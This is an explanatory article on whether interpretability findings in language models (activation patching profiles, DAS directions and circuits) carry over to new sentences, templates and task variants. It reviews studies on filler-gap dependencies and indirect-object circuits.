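# Do causally identified components in language models generalise to new data? Activation patching, learned directions and circuits compared

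## What does it mean for a causally identified component to generalise?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Mechanistic interpretability studies how the network's internal calculations produce those probabilities. Much of this research is causal, meaning that researchers change part of the calculation while the network runs and infer from the output whether that part contributes to some behaviour, such as choosing "is" over "are" after a singular subject. They usually work with a few hundred sentences generated from a template, which lets them control exactly how the sentences differ.

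A causally identified component generalises if it still does the same job on other words, sentence patterns, tasks or languages. Finding the component doesn't establish this, and whether it holds may depend on the method used. Some methods only take measurements, while others first train a set of numbers on the template sentences and can fit those sentences instead of the model. All these experiments need access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

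### The parts that researchers can swap

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most interpretability work now uses. Each token has a residual stream, which at any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) work on one token at a time. Both add their output to the stream, where any later layer can read it.

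A component is any part of the model whose output a researcher can read and replace: one attention head, one MLP block, or the residual stream at one layer and token. The vector it produces on a given input is its activation. The number of components depends heavily on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

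### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Causal experiments start from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, uses pairs like "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Both contain the plural noun "senators" as a distractor, so a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gets the singular case wrong.

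Activation patching on this pair goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the source input, "The authors near the senators", and store its activations.
2. Pick a component, for example the output of one attention head at the last token.
3. Run the model on the base input, "The author near the senators". When the calculation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its activation with the stored one and let the later layers carry on from there.
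4. Compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from the ordinary base run.
5. Undo the change and repeat for the next component.

If the patched model now prefers "are", that head carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Arora and colleagues measure the size of the effect with a log odds-ratio. They multiply the odds of "is" over "are" before the patch by the odds of "are" over "is" after it, then take the logarithm. Suppose "is" is 20 times as likely as "are" before the patch, and "are" is 10 times as likely as "is" after it. The score is log(20 × 10), about 5.3. A component with no effect scores 0. Averaging the scores over many pairs and plotting them by layer and token shows where the information travels. This plot can be called the model's patching profile for that behaviour.

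The components that activation patching identifies depend on the source input and the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt identifies components that handle the language, but may miss those that recall facts, since both prompts need them. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. If two components back each other up, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, so only the first test identifies them.

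Activation patching involves no training, so it has no parameters that could overfit to the prompts. It can still mislead, however, and Heimersheim and Nanda are explicit that a patching result supports claims only about the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

Patching one component at a time is slow, because each needs its own run of the model, and a study of connections between components may have to test many thousands. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. For a component f, with base input b and source input s, the estimate is

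(f(s) − f(b)) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to f, taken at b).

Attribution patching estimates an effect by multiplying how far the activation would move by how sensitive the output is to small movements in that direction. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score everything. However, the estimates can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects for connections (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true size. Estimates can also be too low. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that when the output is locally flat around the starting input, the gradient is close to zero and an important connection gets a low score. The usual fix, introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), is to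 average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Many of the circuit studies use this version, known as EAP-IG.

### Learning a direction

A whole activation holds many things at once. Swapping it moves the subject's number from one sentence to the other, along with whatever else differs there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find the part of the activation that carries one concept and to swap only that. In its one-dimensional form, which Arora and colleagues use, the concept lies along a single direction a, a vector of length one, and the patched activation is

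f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a)a.

The products f(b)·a and f(s)·a are the positions of the base and source activations along the direction a. The formula moves the base activation to the source's position along a and leaves it unchanged in every direction perpendicular to a. For example, if f(b) = (2, 1), f(s) = (−3, 6) and a = (0.6, 0.8), the positions along a are 2 and 3, so the patch adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation and gives (2.6, 1.8). Full activation patching would give (−3, 6), a far larger change.

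The direction comes from training. Starting from a random a, the method adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

− Σ log p(y_s | b, s),

where the sum runs over the training pairs, y_s is the token that suits the source input ("are" in the example), and p is the probability that the patched model gives it while reading the base. The loss is low when the swap reliably makes the model answer as if it had read the source. Only a is fitted. The weights of the language model stay frozen throughout, and the researcher picks the layer and the token by hand.

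The direction a has one parameter for each dimension of the activation, which means hundreds in small models and thousands in larger ones. That is small by the standards of machine learning but not trivial, and Arora and colleagues train it on 400 examples per task. Researchers also commonly train a direction at many layers and tokens and report the best, which is a second, less visible way of fitting to the data.

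DAS was originally more general. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) train a rotation of the whole activation, swap a chosen number of the rotated coordinates, and rotate back. Any such change of coordinates is called a featurizer or alignment map. Some featurizers, such as sparse autoencoders, learn without labels to rewrite activations as sparse combinations of many features. DAS is supervised, because each training pair comes with the answer that the swap should produce.

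The general form of DAS tests a hypothesis about the algorithm that the model follows. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the example of carrying the one in addition. The base input is 17 + 25, which produces a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not. If the model stores the carry in certain features, swapping in the source's values for just those features should make it answer 32 instead of 42. If the swap also brings over the source's digits, the model gives some other number, perhaps 77. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the model's answer matches the hypothesised algorithm's answer under the same change.

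An IIA figure means little unless we know which pairs it was computed on. The main tables in Geiger and colleagues' paper report accuracy on the training data, taking the best of three random starts. That was a reasonable way to show that a good alignment exists, but it doesn't show how well the alignment works on other inputs. Arora and colleagues use a stricter test, evaluating on 100 examples that do not overlap with the training set, though the same templates generate both sets.

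### Circuits and faithfulness

A single component rarely performs a whole task. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, researchers hypothesise, together perform the task. To find one automatically, they score every connection on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-scoring connections, often a few per cent of the total.

The standard check is to disable everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Let m be the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the correct answer and for the answer that the counterfactual input would call for. Then

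faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where m(full) comes from the intact model, m(C) from the model with only the circuit left working, and m(empty) from the model with nothing left working. "Disabled" here usually means overwritten with activations from the counterfactual input. With every component overwritten, the model in effect reads the counterfactual sentence and prefers the wrong answer, which is why m(empty) is often negative.

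Suppose m(full) = 4, m(empty) = −2 and m(C) = 3.4. The circuit recovers 5.4 of the 6 points between the empty model and the full one, so its faithfulness is 0.9. Dividing 3.4 by 4 would give 0.85, but this ignores the empty model's score of −2. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. If m(C) = 4.6, it is 1.1, because the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does (some of the discarded components were reducing that preference). If m(C) = −2.6, it is −0.1, because the circuit scores lower than the empty model.

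Faithfulness also varies with circuit size, so a single score partly reflects how many connections the researchers chose to keep. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve.

Building a circuit from patching or attribution scores involves no gradient descent on its contents. The circuit is still fitted in a limited sense, because its list of connections depends on the discovery data. A connection that matters only for sentences missing from that data will be left out.

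### Three things that "generalises" can mean

Suppose a researcher has studied subject-verb agreement on "The author near the senators" and now turns to new sentences. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about the prompts it was run on. Extending the claim to other prompts is a further step, known in causal inference as transportability. Interpretability papers use the word "generalises" for at least three forms of this step.

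In one sense, a component generalises if its activation patching profile recurs on new data. The researcher runs patching again on new sentences, with new source inputs, and checks whether the same layers and heads have large effects. Every score is measured afresh on the new data, so only the expectation about which layers and heads matter is carried over.

Another test is to reuse a circuit. The researcher keeps the components found on the old sentences, disables everything else, and measures faithfulness on the new ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) run this test on variants of the same task in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

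In the last case, the researcher reuses a direction. They train it with DAS on the old sentences, freeze it, and swap activations along it in the new ones.

Predicting that a circuit will work on new sentences is riskier than predicting that the patching profile will recur, because the circuit prediction also covers the components left out. If the circuit holds 5% of the connections, the prediction is that the model can do without the other 95% on the new sentences. If one more head becomes necessary there, the faithfulness score may drop sharply while the patching map looks almost the same overall. The circuit's components must also work together, because the faithfulness test removes the rest of the model all at once, whereas patching scores each component with the rest intact.

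A reused direction can fail even at the right head and layer if the concept lies along a different line inside the activation. Suppose that in the new sentences the base and source activations differ by an amount d along some direction u, and that the frozen direction a makes an angle θ with u. The swap then moves the activation only d·cos²θ along u, which is half of the change the model would need at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60 degrees. Patching the whole activation produces the full change d at any angle, because it copies the entire source activation. A direction trained on narrow data may also have been wrong from the start, because it picked up something that only correlated with the concept in the training sentences.

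A patching profile can recur on new sentences even when a learned direction fails on the same sentences in the same model. This affects any comparison between the methods. For example, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compares patching measured afresh on each test set with a DAS direction trained once, so the direction faced a harder test. But a frozen direction that still controls the output on unfamiliar sentences is better evidence of a shared representation than two similar patching profiles, which could arise simply because certain components are heavily used in every task.

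Circuits with different parts can still perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement from five models, using inputs from different frequency bands. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found in one band worked almost as well in the others, with a transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99. Circuits from repeated draws within a band differed about as much as circuits from different bands, so much of the structural difference was noise in the extraction. Researchers therefore need to test function before they interpret low overlap between two circuits as evidence of a second mechanism.

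### The model's success and the explanation's success

Whether a language model performs well on new data is easily confused with whether the explanation of the model still describes what it does there, but either can be true without the other.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small two-layer transformers to match brackets in nested sequences, then simplified them in ways researchers use to interpret models. One simplification reduced the vectors that steer attention to four dimensions. On bracket patterns seen in training, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unseen patterns, the original stayed close to perfect, but the simplified version's predictions diverged from it. Another simplification made each token attend to exactly one other token. On sequences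 nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate and this version did slightly better. That is also a failure of explanation, because the simplified version predicts successes that the original does not have.

An explanation can in principle hold even where the model fails, if it predicts the failure. Most current tests cannot detect this. For its tests of causal variables, *MIB* drops every example on which the model gets the base input or any counterfactual input wrong. It also recommends studying a mechanism only in models that can do the task (GPT-2 Small gets 0% on addition, so it has no adding mechanism to study). These precautions are sensible, but when the data shifts, dropping examples can shrink the test set, unnoticed, to the new sentences most like the old ones.

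Including the model's failures causes a different problem. If the model barely prefers the correct answer on the new data, m(full) and m(empty) are close together and the faithfulness ratio becomes unstable. With m(full) = 0.1, m(empty) = −0.1 and m(C) = 0.4, the ratio is 2.5, and we can learn almost nothing about the circuit from it. Readers can interpret a transfer result only if they also know the full model's accuracy on the same data.

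### What can shift

"New data" can mean many things. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on how language models themselves generalise and sorted the tests into six types: compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, and robustness. Studies of internal mechanisms have mostly used a narrower set of shifts. The table lists them, starting from "The author near the senators".

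| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The words in the slots | "The pilot near the dancers" |
| Template | The frame around the slots, with the same grammar at its core | "Apparently, the author near the senators" |
| Construction | The grammatical structure that links the two words | "The author that the senators like" |
| Complexity | How much the model has to keep track of | "The author near the senators behind the judge" |
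| Task | What the model has to work out | Completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" |
| Language | The language of the input | "La autora cerca de los senadores" |
| Natural text | Sentences that people wrote for other purposes | A sentence from a newspaper with a singular subject |

These changes are ordered only roughly by difficulty, and a single experiment often makes several of them at once. For example, a new template usually brings new words, and a new language changes nearly everything. When a finding fails after several changes, the result alone does not show which one was responsible.

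*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) shows why it helps to consider them separately. Its circuit for agreement generalised to other templates, 36 new verb pairs, naturalistic sentences and most small alterations to the original template, but failed when an adverb came just before the verb. When the study moved the circuit's activations between templates, those from the longer templates worked well in the simplest one, but those from the simplest did not work well in the others. Transfer from A to B therefore does not guarantee transfer from B to A, and a study needs to test both directions to show that both work.

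*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues for testing a hypothesis on shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. In the template "The author near the senators", the subject is always the second word, so a direction that tracks whether the second word is singular or plural would pass every test drawn from that template, whatever nouns filled the slots. Adding "Apparently," at the front makes the subject the third word without changing the rule for agreement.

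## What happened when activation patching and DAS were tested on the same new sentences?

Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested activation patching and DAS on two sets of sentences. One set closely resembled the DAS training sentences, and the other had different words and a different template. Activation patching scored about the same on both sets, while DAS scored lower on the unfamiliar one. They conclude that DAS probably overfitted, so that its direction captured features of the dataset instead of the grammar. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, because the two methods were tested differently.

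### The sentences

The study is mainly about filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. A model that has kept track of the filler should predict a full stop next. In "The man knows that the teacher liked", the verb lacks an object, so the model should predict a word such as "her".

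Constructions that look quite different share this property. Kumon and Yanaka use seven of them, and the shorter Japanese version of their study, *言語モデルにおける共通統語メカニズムの分析* (2026), gives a minimal pair for each.

| Construction | Minimal pair | Expected next token |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | The man knows [who/that] the teacher liked | . / her |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | The boy wondered [who/if] the doctor admired | . / him |
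| Direct question | Then, [who/–] did the customer choose | ? / them |
| Relative clause | The customer [who/and] the lady sounded like | . / me |
| Cleft | It was [the man/clear] that the boss scared | . / him |
| Pseudo-cleft | [Who/That] the dancer is listening to | is / you |
| Topicalisation | Actually, [the kid/–] the guest hated | . / them |

If a model uses the same components for all seven, it has probably learned something more abstract than seven separate patterns.

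The study also covers negative polarity items, words such as "any" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "The host will sleep if the guest eats" can continue with "any", but when "while" replaces "if", the natural continuation is "some". The eight constructions that provide the context are conditionals, the determiner "no", the quantifier "all", superlatives, direct questions, embedded questions and two uses of "only". Pairs about capital cities, such as "Tokyo is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", serve as a control.

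For each construction, Kumon and Yanaka generated 200 training examples, 50 in-distribution (ID) test examples and 50 out-of-distribution (OOD) test examples. They then doubled each set by swapping the base and source inputs, which also balanced the two answers. The training and ID sentences share a template and vocabulary, while the OOD sentences use a different template and a separate vocabulary.

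### The score

Both methods receive a log-odds score. Let b be the base input, s the source input and y the correct next token for b. The score for one pair is

log [ p(y | b) / p(y | s) × p*(y | s, b) / p*(y | b, s) ],

where p is the probability from the intact model and p*(y | b, s) is the probability of y when the model reads b with the chosen component's activation patched in from s. In p*(y | s, b) the roles are reversed.

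Suppose a full stop has probability 0.2 after the sentence with "who" and 0.02 after the sentence with "that". Patching one component lowers the first probability to 0.05, and patching it in the other direction raises the second to 0.1. The score is log(0.2/0.02 × 0.1/0.05) = log 20, about 3.0. A patch that fully swapped the two probabilities would score log 100, about 4.6.

Arora and colleagues' version compares two tokens after one sentence, while this one compares one token after two sentences. The two versions give the same average if every pair appears in both directions. But Kumon and Yanaka use only one direction for negative polarity, so those scores are not on the same scale as earlier results.

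The value for a complete exchange depends on how sharply the model distinguishes the two sentences. If the model were less confident about the grammar of the OOD sentences, every method's score would tend to fall. Activation patching's scores held up on the same sentences, so the model's uncertainty is unlikely to explain why DAS did worse.

### What activation patching found

Pythia 1B, the model used for most of the results, has 16 layers with eight attention heads each. Three of these 128 heads have high scores at the last token in all the filler-gap constructions: 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer first, then head). The last token's score in the residual stream rises sharply at layer 7, where two of the three heads are. Kumon and Yanaka infer that these heads carry information about the filler from earlier tokens to the last one, where the model makes its prediction.

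The constructions also share a small set of components in the other models (Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, and Gemma 3 1B and 12B), though in deeper models these components tend to be in earlier layers. The negative polarity contexts don't share a common pattern. With "no", the residual stream scores rise in earlier layers than with the other contexts, and with superlatives, head 7.5 is unusually prominent. This contrast is reassuring, because we would learn little from a method that picked out the same heads for every kind of grammar.

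The filler-gap scores also have similar distributions on the ID and OOD sentences, but part of that similarity is guaranteed. When two sentences differ only in the filler, replacing the filler's vector before the first layer amounts to replacing the whole sentence, so the score is high on any data that the model handles well. The score is also high for the last token after the final layer, because that vector determines the prediction. Residual stream maps of different datasets will therefore agree at these two points, though they can differ in between, for example in the layer at which information reaches the last token. The patching setup doesn't guarantee which heads will score highly, so the recurrence of the same three heads is better evidence of generalisation.

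Kumon and Yanaka also ran activation patching on 20 naturally occurring sentences with embedded questions, from a corpus of English web text. The same three heads scored highly, and the residual stream pattern matched the one from the templates. Twenty sentences of one type is a small sample, but the result shows that the finding isn't confined to generated text. Kumon and Yanaka did not run DAS on these sentences.

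### Strengthening the three heads

If heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 process filler-gap dependencies, strengthening them might improve the model's grammar. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by a factor α and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They kept only pairs in which both sentences have the same number of tokens, since a difference in length distorts the comparison.

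With α above 1, accuracy on the filler-gap items improved or stayed at its ceiling. In most patterns with room to improve, it rose steadily as α went from 0.8 to 1.5. Accuracy also improved on subject gaps, gaps after prepositions and long-distance dependencies, although the heads had been chosen using object gaps. This tests whether activation patching's findings transfer, because the list of heads stayed fixed while the data and the task changed.

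BLiMP is not entirely new data, however, because Kumon and Yanaka built their own sentences by adapting its generation script and using its vocabulary of 4,275 words. The overall trends were similar on SyntaxGym, another grammar benchmark, but it has only about 20 to 40 items per pattern, compared with 1,000 in BLiMP.

Strengthening the heads also helped with other kinds of grammar, including binding, quantifiers and negative polarity items. For subject-verb agreement, the gains all came from sentences with a distractor between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track hierarchical structure more generally. That is plausible, but they don't report strengthening other heads for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the benefit is specific to these three.

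Their last check used HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another and is designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. They scaled the corresponding attention heads in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B.

| Factor α | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

The trend is in the expected direction. But guessing would give 50%, so the unmodified model can barely do the task, and a gain of 2.6 points is weak evidence of how a competent model would do it.

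### Training on six constructions and testing on the seventh

Kumon and Yanaka took their method of training DAS from *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025), a study of whether language models process the same seven constructions with a common mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each construction in turn. If a direction learned from questions and clefts also controls the model's predictions in topicalised sentences, the constructions probably share a representation.

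They trained a separate direction for every layer and for every token position from the filler onwards, in Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and report the score at the best layer for each position. They used two controls to check that the directions are specific to filler-gap dependencies. The first is subject-verb agreement, and the second uses sentences in which the answer is again a full stop or a word such as "him", but depends on whether the verb takes an object ("ran" or "liked"). A direction that merely made full stops more likely would do well on the second control. In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on held-out constructions than on either control, at every position.

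Each construction also came in an animate version ("who the man liked") and an inanimate one ("what the man built"). Switching between them changes several words but not the grammar. Boguraev and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effects of both changes. Adding up its coefficients for Pythia 1.4B gives these average scores.

| Position | Trained construction, same animacy | Held-out construction, same animacy | Trained construction, other animacy | Held-out construction, other animacy |
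|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

Moving to an unseen construction halves the score at the filler and makes almost no difference at the verb. Switching animacy within a familiar construction lowers the score more, by about 70% at the filler and nearly 40% at the verb. In the two larger models, switching animacy also lowers the score more than a new construction does at both positions. The learned directions were therefore often more sensitive to a modest change of words than to a change of construction.

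The held-out constructions were new in grammar but not in wording. No test sentence appeared in the training set, but the templates shared a short frame ("the man liked") and many of the same answers. Even switching animacy left the answer for the gap sentence unchanged: it is a full stop after both "I know who the man liked" and "I know what the man built". The study was a good test of whether constructions share a representation, but it was not strictly an out-of-distribution test, because a direction partly tied to those words and answers could still have scored well.

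In a further experiment, Boguraev and colleagues changed the sentence structure more. They took directions trained on single-clause sentences and applied them to two-clause sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to the first noun, where the two kinds of sentence still look alike. Their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered gradually towards the second. Frozen directions had therefore already transferred unevenly before Kumon and Yanaka ran their comparison.

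### DAS on the OOD sentences

Kumon and Yanaka trained one-dimensional DAS on Pythia 1B for 100 steps, with four examples per step. They applied it to the residual stream, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the individual heads. Their main figure shows the results for embedded questions after "know". They trained the direction for each construction on the other constructions, as the Japanese version states explicitly, so the direction in this figure came from embedded questions after "wonder", direct questions, relative clauses, clefts, pseudo-clefts and topicalisation.

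In the residual stream, DAS scored lower on the out-of-distribution (OOD) sentences than on the in-distribution (ID) ones, while activation patching showed a consistent pattern on both. In the attention outputs, DAS scored lower than activation patching even on the ID sentences, especially in the early and middle layers. A researcher who relied on DAS alone would overestimate the importance of the later layers. The two methods agreed most closely on individual heads, although DAS still scored lower on the OOD sentences and somewhat overestimated the importance of the later heads. The other six filler-gap constructions showed the same trends.

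The label "in-distribution" (ID) is only partly accurate for DAS, because even the ID sentences used a construction and a template that were absent from its training data. They shared vocabulary with the training sentences, and perhaps the general style of the templates. The learned direction worked better on these sentences than on the out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, so it had learned something that extends beyond a single construction. If it overfitted, it more likely overfitted to wording common to all the training constructions.

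The construction in the main figure may also be a hard case. Boguraev and colleagues found noticeably weaker transfer to embedded questions and relative clauses than to the other constructions. They suggest that models see these two often enough to develop separate mechanisms for them. A corpus of 16,622 English sentences contained 308 embedded questions and 504 relative clauses, but only 20 clefts and six pseudo-clefts. The drop on OOD data also appears for the rarer constructions, so the choice of construction can't fully explain it, but that choice could make the results in the main figure worse than is typical.

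### Is overfitting the right explanation?

Activation patching took fresh activations from every OOD sentence, while DAS reused a fixed direction. DAS's lower scores could therefore mean that it overfitted, or that its direction was right for the training sentences but the model represents the filler along a somewhat different direction in the OOD sentences. Training a second direction on OOD examples would help to distinguish between these explanations.

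Activation patching also replaced more of the activation than DAS did. In the residual stream of Pythia 1B, it swapped all 2,048 dimensions, while DAS swapped one. If the model represents the filler in several dimensions, and the OOD sentences rely on a different mixture of them, swapping a single direction will miss part of the signal that a full swap carries. This would be a limitation of one-dimensional DAS, not necessarily of supervised methods in general. It might also help explain why DAS came closer to activation patching on individual heads, whose outputs have only 256 dimensions and contain less unrelated information.

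DAS can score higher than activation patching while swapping fewer dimensions, because it trains its direction to maximise the effect, whereas activation patching involves no training. Arora and colleagues measured both on sentences such as "I know what the uncle grabbed". In Pythia 31M, DAS scored 8.87 and swapping the whole activation scored 4.14. A DAS direction can therefore push the model's output further than the full source activation would. Some of DAS's drop on OOD data could come from losing this extra push, with the ordinary effect of the filler still intact. This is hard to judge because Kumon and Yanaka present the comparison as heatmaps without average scores.

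The vocabulary and the template changed together, but the vocabulary is the more likely cause of the drop. For a held-out construction, both the ID and OOD templates were new to the direction, but only the OOD sentences also had new words. The animacy results also suggest that vocabulary matters, since changing just a few words weakened a direction considerably. This evidence is indirect, though, and the OOD templates might differ from the training templates in ways that the ID templates do not.

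DAS also probably did not memorise individual sentences. A hundred steps of four examples use 400 examples, which was one pass through the data for Arora and colleagues, who trained on one task at a time. Six constructions with 400 examples each would provide 2,400, so 100 steps would use only a sixth of them. Kumon and Yanaka also tried 50 and 200 steps and higher and lower learning rates, and saw largely the same trends. If the direction did fit the wrong thing, it was probably because the training sentences were too similar, and generating more from the same templates and vocabulary would not help.

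Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once. DAS starts from a random direction, so another run might give a different result, and they report no estimate of that variation. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that appears in all seven constructions. But the seven results are not independent, because any two of the training sets share five of their six constructions. The comparison also covers only one English-language model with a billion parameters.

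Even with these reservations, the OOD test affects how to interpret earlier DAS results. According to the Japanese version, earlier researchers found that DAS scores rose sharply in the late layers at the last token, and concluded that those layers had the most causal influence. That rise did not appear on the OOD sentences, and activation patching identified heads in the early to middle layers instead. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that DAS overrates late components because its training rewards any change that makes the right token more likely, and late components are closest to the output. Held-out sentences from the original templates would not have revealed the problem, because the scores rise on those too.

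## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain another version?

Kumon and Yanaka's DAS direction lost some of its effect when they froze it and applied it to unfamiliar sentences. A circuit might generalise better because it is only a list of connections, with no trained direction. Rai and colleagues tested this by finding circuits for 32 variants of four tasks and running them on other variants of the same task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked well enough on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in the other 7 neither did.

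Circuits also often fail to carry over to other versions of a task, but it is less clear how much we can learn about the model from this. A circuit can fail on new prompts because it was poor to begin with, and even one that succeeds on them can describe the model badly.

### The indirect-object circuit on prompts that should break it

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) located it in GPT-2 Small, using 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The circuit is thought to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

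In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. One version inserts the sentence "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. A longer version mentions Mary three times. They measured how much higher the log probability of "Mary" was than that of "John", in both the full model and the isolated circuit.

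| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Extended circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary mentioned once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.79 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakened as the prompts got more confusing, but the circuit's did not. On the longest prompts, the circuit's preference was more than twice as strong as the model's.

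Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the way researchers test circuits, which is to overwrite every path outside the circuit, in this case with average activations. The original circuit has paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but no such paths from other words, because ordinary prompts repeat only "John". On the new prompts, the full model detects both repetitions. Head 8.6, which helps to steer the model away from repeated names, divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The ablation in effect gives the isolated circuit the answer by removing the path from "Mary", so the same head attends mostly to "John" and the circuit avoids the wrong answer more reliably than the full model does.

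Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found used all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections from the second "Mary" and, for the longest prompts, another 10 from the third. They call this strong generalisation. The term fits the heads, since a search of the whole model found no others with comparable effects, but it fits the circuit less well, because the original circuit described the model badly until they added the missing connections.

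Whether a circuit carries over to another version of a task therefore depends on the kind of component it is made of. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were largely the same across individual examples of one task, but circuits made of individual neurons were not.

### Four tasks in 32 variants

Rai and colleagues moved from one circuit to many. They used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

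| Task | Example and answer | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary) | 7, including a different name order, the passive, three people, and letters instead of names |
| Entity binding | "The coin is in box K, the lamp is in box T. Box K contains the" (coin) | 17, covering lists of two to eight items, questions about each of eight positions, other punctuation, and coloured boxes |
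| Addition | "10 + 50 =" (60) | 5, with two or three numbers or with the sum phrased in words |
| Sequence completion | "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam" (Rachel) | 3, which differ in how far back the model must look to identify the pattern |

The study compared two variants of a task only if they differed in just one of syntax, complexity or the kind of words used. It also excluded a model from any task it performed too poorly, so GPT-2 was tested only on indirect object identification and sequence completion, and only Llama was tested on addition.

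For each variant they scored the connections on 600 prompts with EAP-IG, the form of attribution patching that averages gradients, and kept the top 5%. They then measured faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts. Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. When the circuit from variant i runs on the prompts of variant j, its shortfall is

f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

The baseline for a transferred circuit is the score of the circuit found on the target variant, not the transferred circuit's score on its original variant. This is sensible because both scores then use the same prompts and are measured against the same full model's behaviour. For example, GPT-2's circuit for letters ("Person X and Person Y") scores 0.83 on letter prompts, and its circuit for names scores 0.56 on them, a shortfall of 0.27.

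Some shortfall could arise by chance, because 200 prompts give only an estimate of faithfulness. Rai and colleagues set a noise floor for each variant by bootstrapping. They drew two samples of 200 prompts from the test set with replacement and recorded the gap between their faithfulness scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the gaps as the floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. For names and letters in GPT-2, the floor is 4.0 points, so a shortfall of 27 points is a clear failure.

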